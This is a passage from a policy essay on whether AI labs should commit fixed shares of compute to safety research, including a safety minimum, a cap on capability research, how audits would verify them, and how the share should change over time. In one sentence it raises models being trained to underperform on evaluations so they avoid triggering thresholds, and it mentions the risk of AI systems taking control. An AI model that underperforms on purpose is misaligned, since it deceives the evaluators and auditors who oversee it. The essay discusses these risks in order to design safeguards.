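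ptd admits that this reasoning is heavily simplified, and it is hard to see why a hack and a reactor accident should lie on the same scale. The threshold has a better justification in Kydland and Prescott's argument. A lab can agree to a future share more easily while the cost is distant, and the agreement will be in place when the pressure comes. It would need a penalty, though, because the lab could otherwise abandon the share on the day its model scored 205. It could also delay testing the model or train it to underperform. AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks.

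The AI Futures Project's own plan would have the government require at least 25 per cent of compute for safety research and 70 per cent for serving customers. At a lab with 10,000 GPUs, that would leave 500 for capability research. To avoid disputes over what counts as safety, the lab would have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on the safety compute, with limited exceptions. If it used those chips for capability research, it would bear the full cost of work that its competitors could also use.

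Publication may discourage researchers from using the lab's real training code in their experiments, because publishing the code would reveal trade secrets, and results from a simplified system may apply less well to the real one. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests letting auditors approve redactions, starting with a minimum safety share of about 5 per cent of compute, and raising the minimum once the arrangement seems to work. Its forecast assumes that, even at 25 per cent, the safety compute would speed up capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute spent on capability research.

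### A cap in place of a minimum

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen instead propose limiting the share of compute that a lab may spend on capability research and letting the lab decide how to use the rest. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

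Such a cap would be a drastic change. At the lab with 10,000 GPUs, capability research would get 1,500. The release run described earlier needs 540,000 GPU-days, so it would take 360 days even if the lab ran no other capability experiments.

The cap doesn't guarantee that safety researchers would get the compute it frees. In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab cuts capability research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20. The share for research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4 per cent to 11, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 per cent to 51. Most of the freed compute therefore earns revenue, which would make a cap easier for a company to accept than a large minimum for safety.

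To show that it is keeping to the cap, a lab would publish totals from its log of workloads, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the lab had not classed as capability research, and an outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, it is tolerable for a rule that moves nearly half of a lab's chips, but it is more than the 4 per cent that non-capability research gets in their example before the change.

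Other researchers favour making a lab wait some months before using a new model in its own AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A delay wouldn't give safety researchers any chips, and checking it would require much the same records, because a lab could run the forbidden model on hidden compute.

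### The case against a fixed share

A small team may be unable to use all the compute it gets. With 25 people, the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2,000 GPUs come to 80 per person, and researchers who have to keep them busy may run experiments that aren't worth doing. This is a good reason not to raise the share to 20 per cent all at once. A lab could instead raise it in stages as it hires, lend out what the team isn't using, or give the surplus to outside researchers. The AI Futures Project's plan would let labs meet the minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits. Safety work may also eventually need fewer people per chip, since AI systems could do more of it, as Sutskever and Leike planned in 2023.

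Some of the most useful safety work happens inside the main training run, where it is hard to count towards a separate share of compute. Suppose 2 per cent of the release run's compute goes to training the model to be honest. The lab could count 10,800 GPU-days as safety work, or argue that all 540,000 helped produce an honest model. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, it could count none of the work if the training also made the model more capable. A lab that had to meet a target might move its best safety researchers off the main model and into separate projects that are easier to count. The least bad solution may be to limit the promised share to research, and to cover the training of released models with rules about how those models behave.

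If a lab gives up a fifth of its chips, its rivals may not follow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A lab that acts alone accepts a delay that the others avoid. In the example, the delay was seven and a half days, which a leading lab could probably survive, but delays add up over several releases.

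A law that covered every American lab would remove the domestic part of this problem. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, though the AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would slow them too, because they would have weaker models to copy and fewer methods to steal. This seems plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but the effect would matter less if they caught up. A lab acting alone can also take the safety compute from the share that serves customers, which in Gan's model reduces revenue without delaying new capabilities.

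A quota can also become a ceiling. Once a lab has promised 20 per cent, a manager can refuse requests for more by saying that safety already has its share, even if the promise says "at least". It would help if the lab also published how much extra compute the safety team requested and how much it received, because outsiders could then see repeated refusals.

There is good reason to think the right share changes over time. AI Futures Project objects to its own constant percentages because they gain most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. It would rather gain that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI could help with the research. Gan finds that safety work that draws on customers' compute should come early, because knowledge takes time to accumulate and then reduces risk at every later stage. In the model's baseline, this lowers the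 probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a more optimistic starting estimate.

These two conclusions are compatible, because one concerns when to slow capability research and the other when to pay for safety research. Neither supports keeping the same percentage for years. A lab could instead commit to a schedule, with a minimum for each year or each level of capability, and require 90 days' notice for any reduction. It would need to set the later figures at the start, because managers who waited until a new model was ready would be choosing them under the pressure that the promise was meant to withstand.
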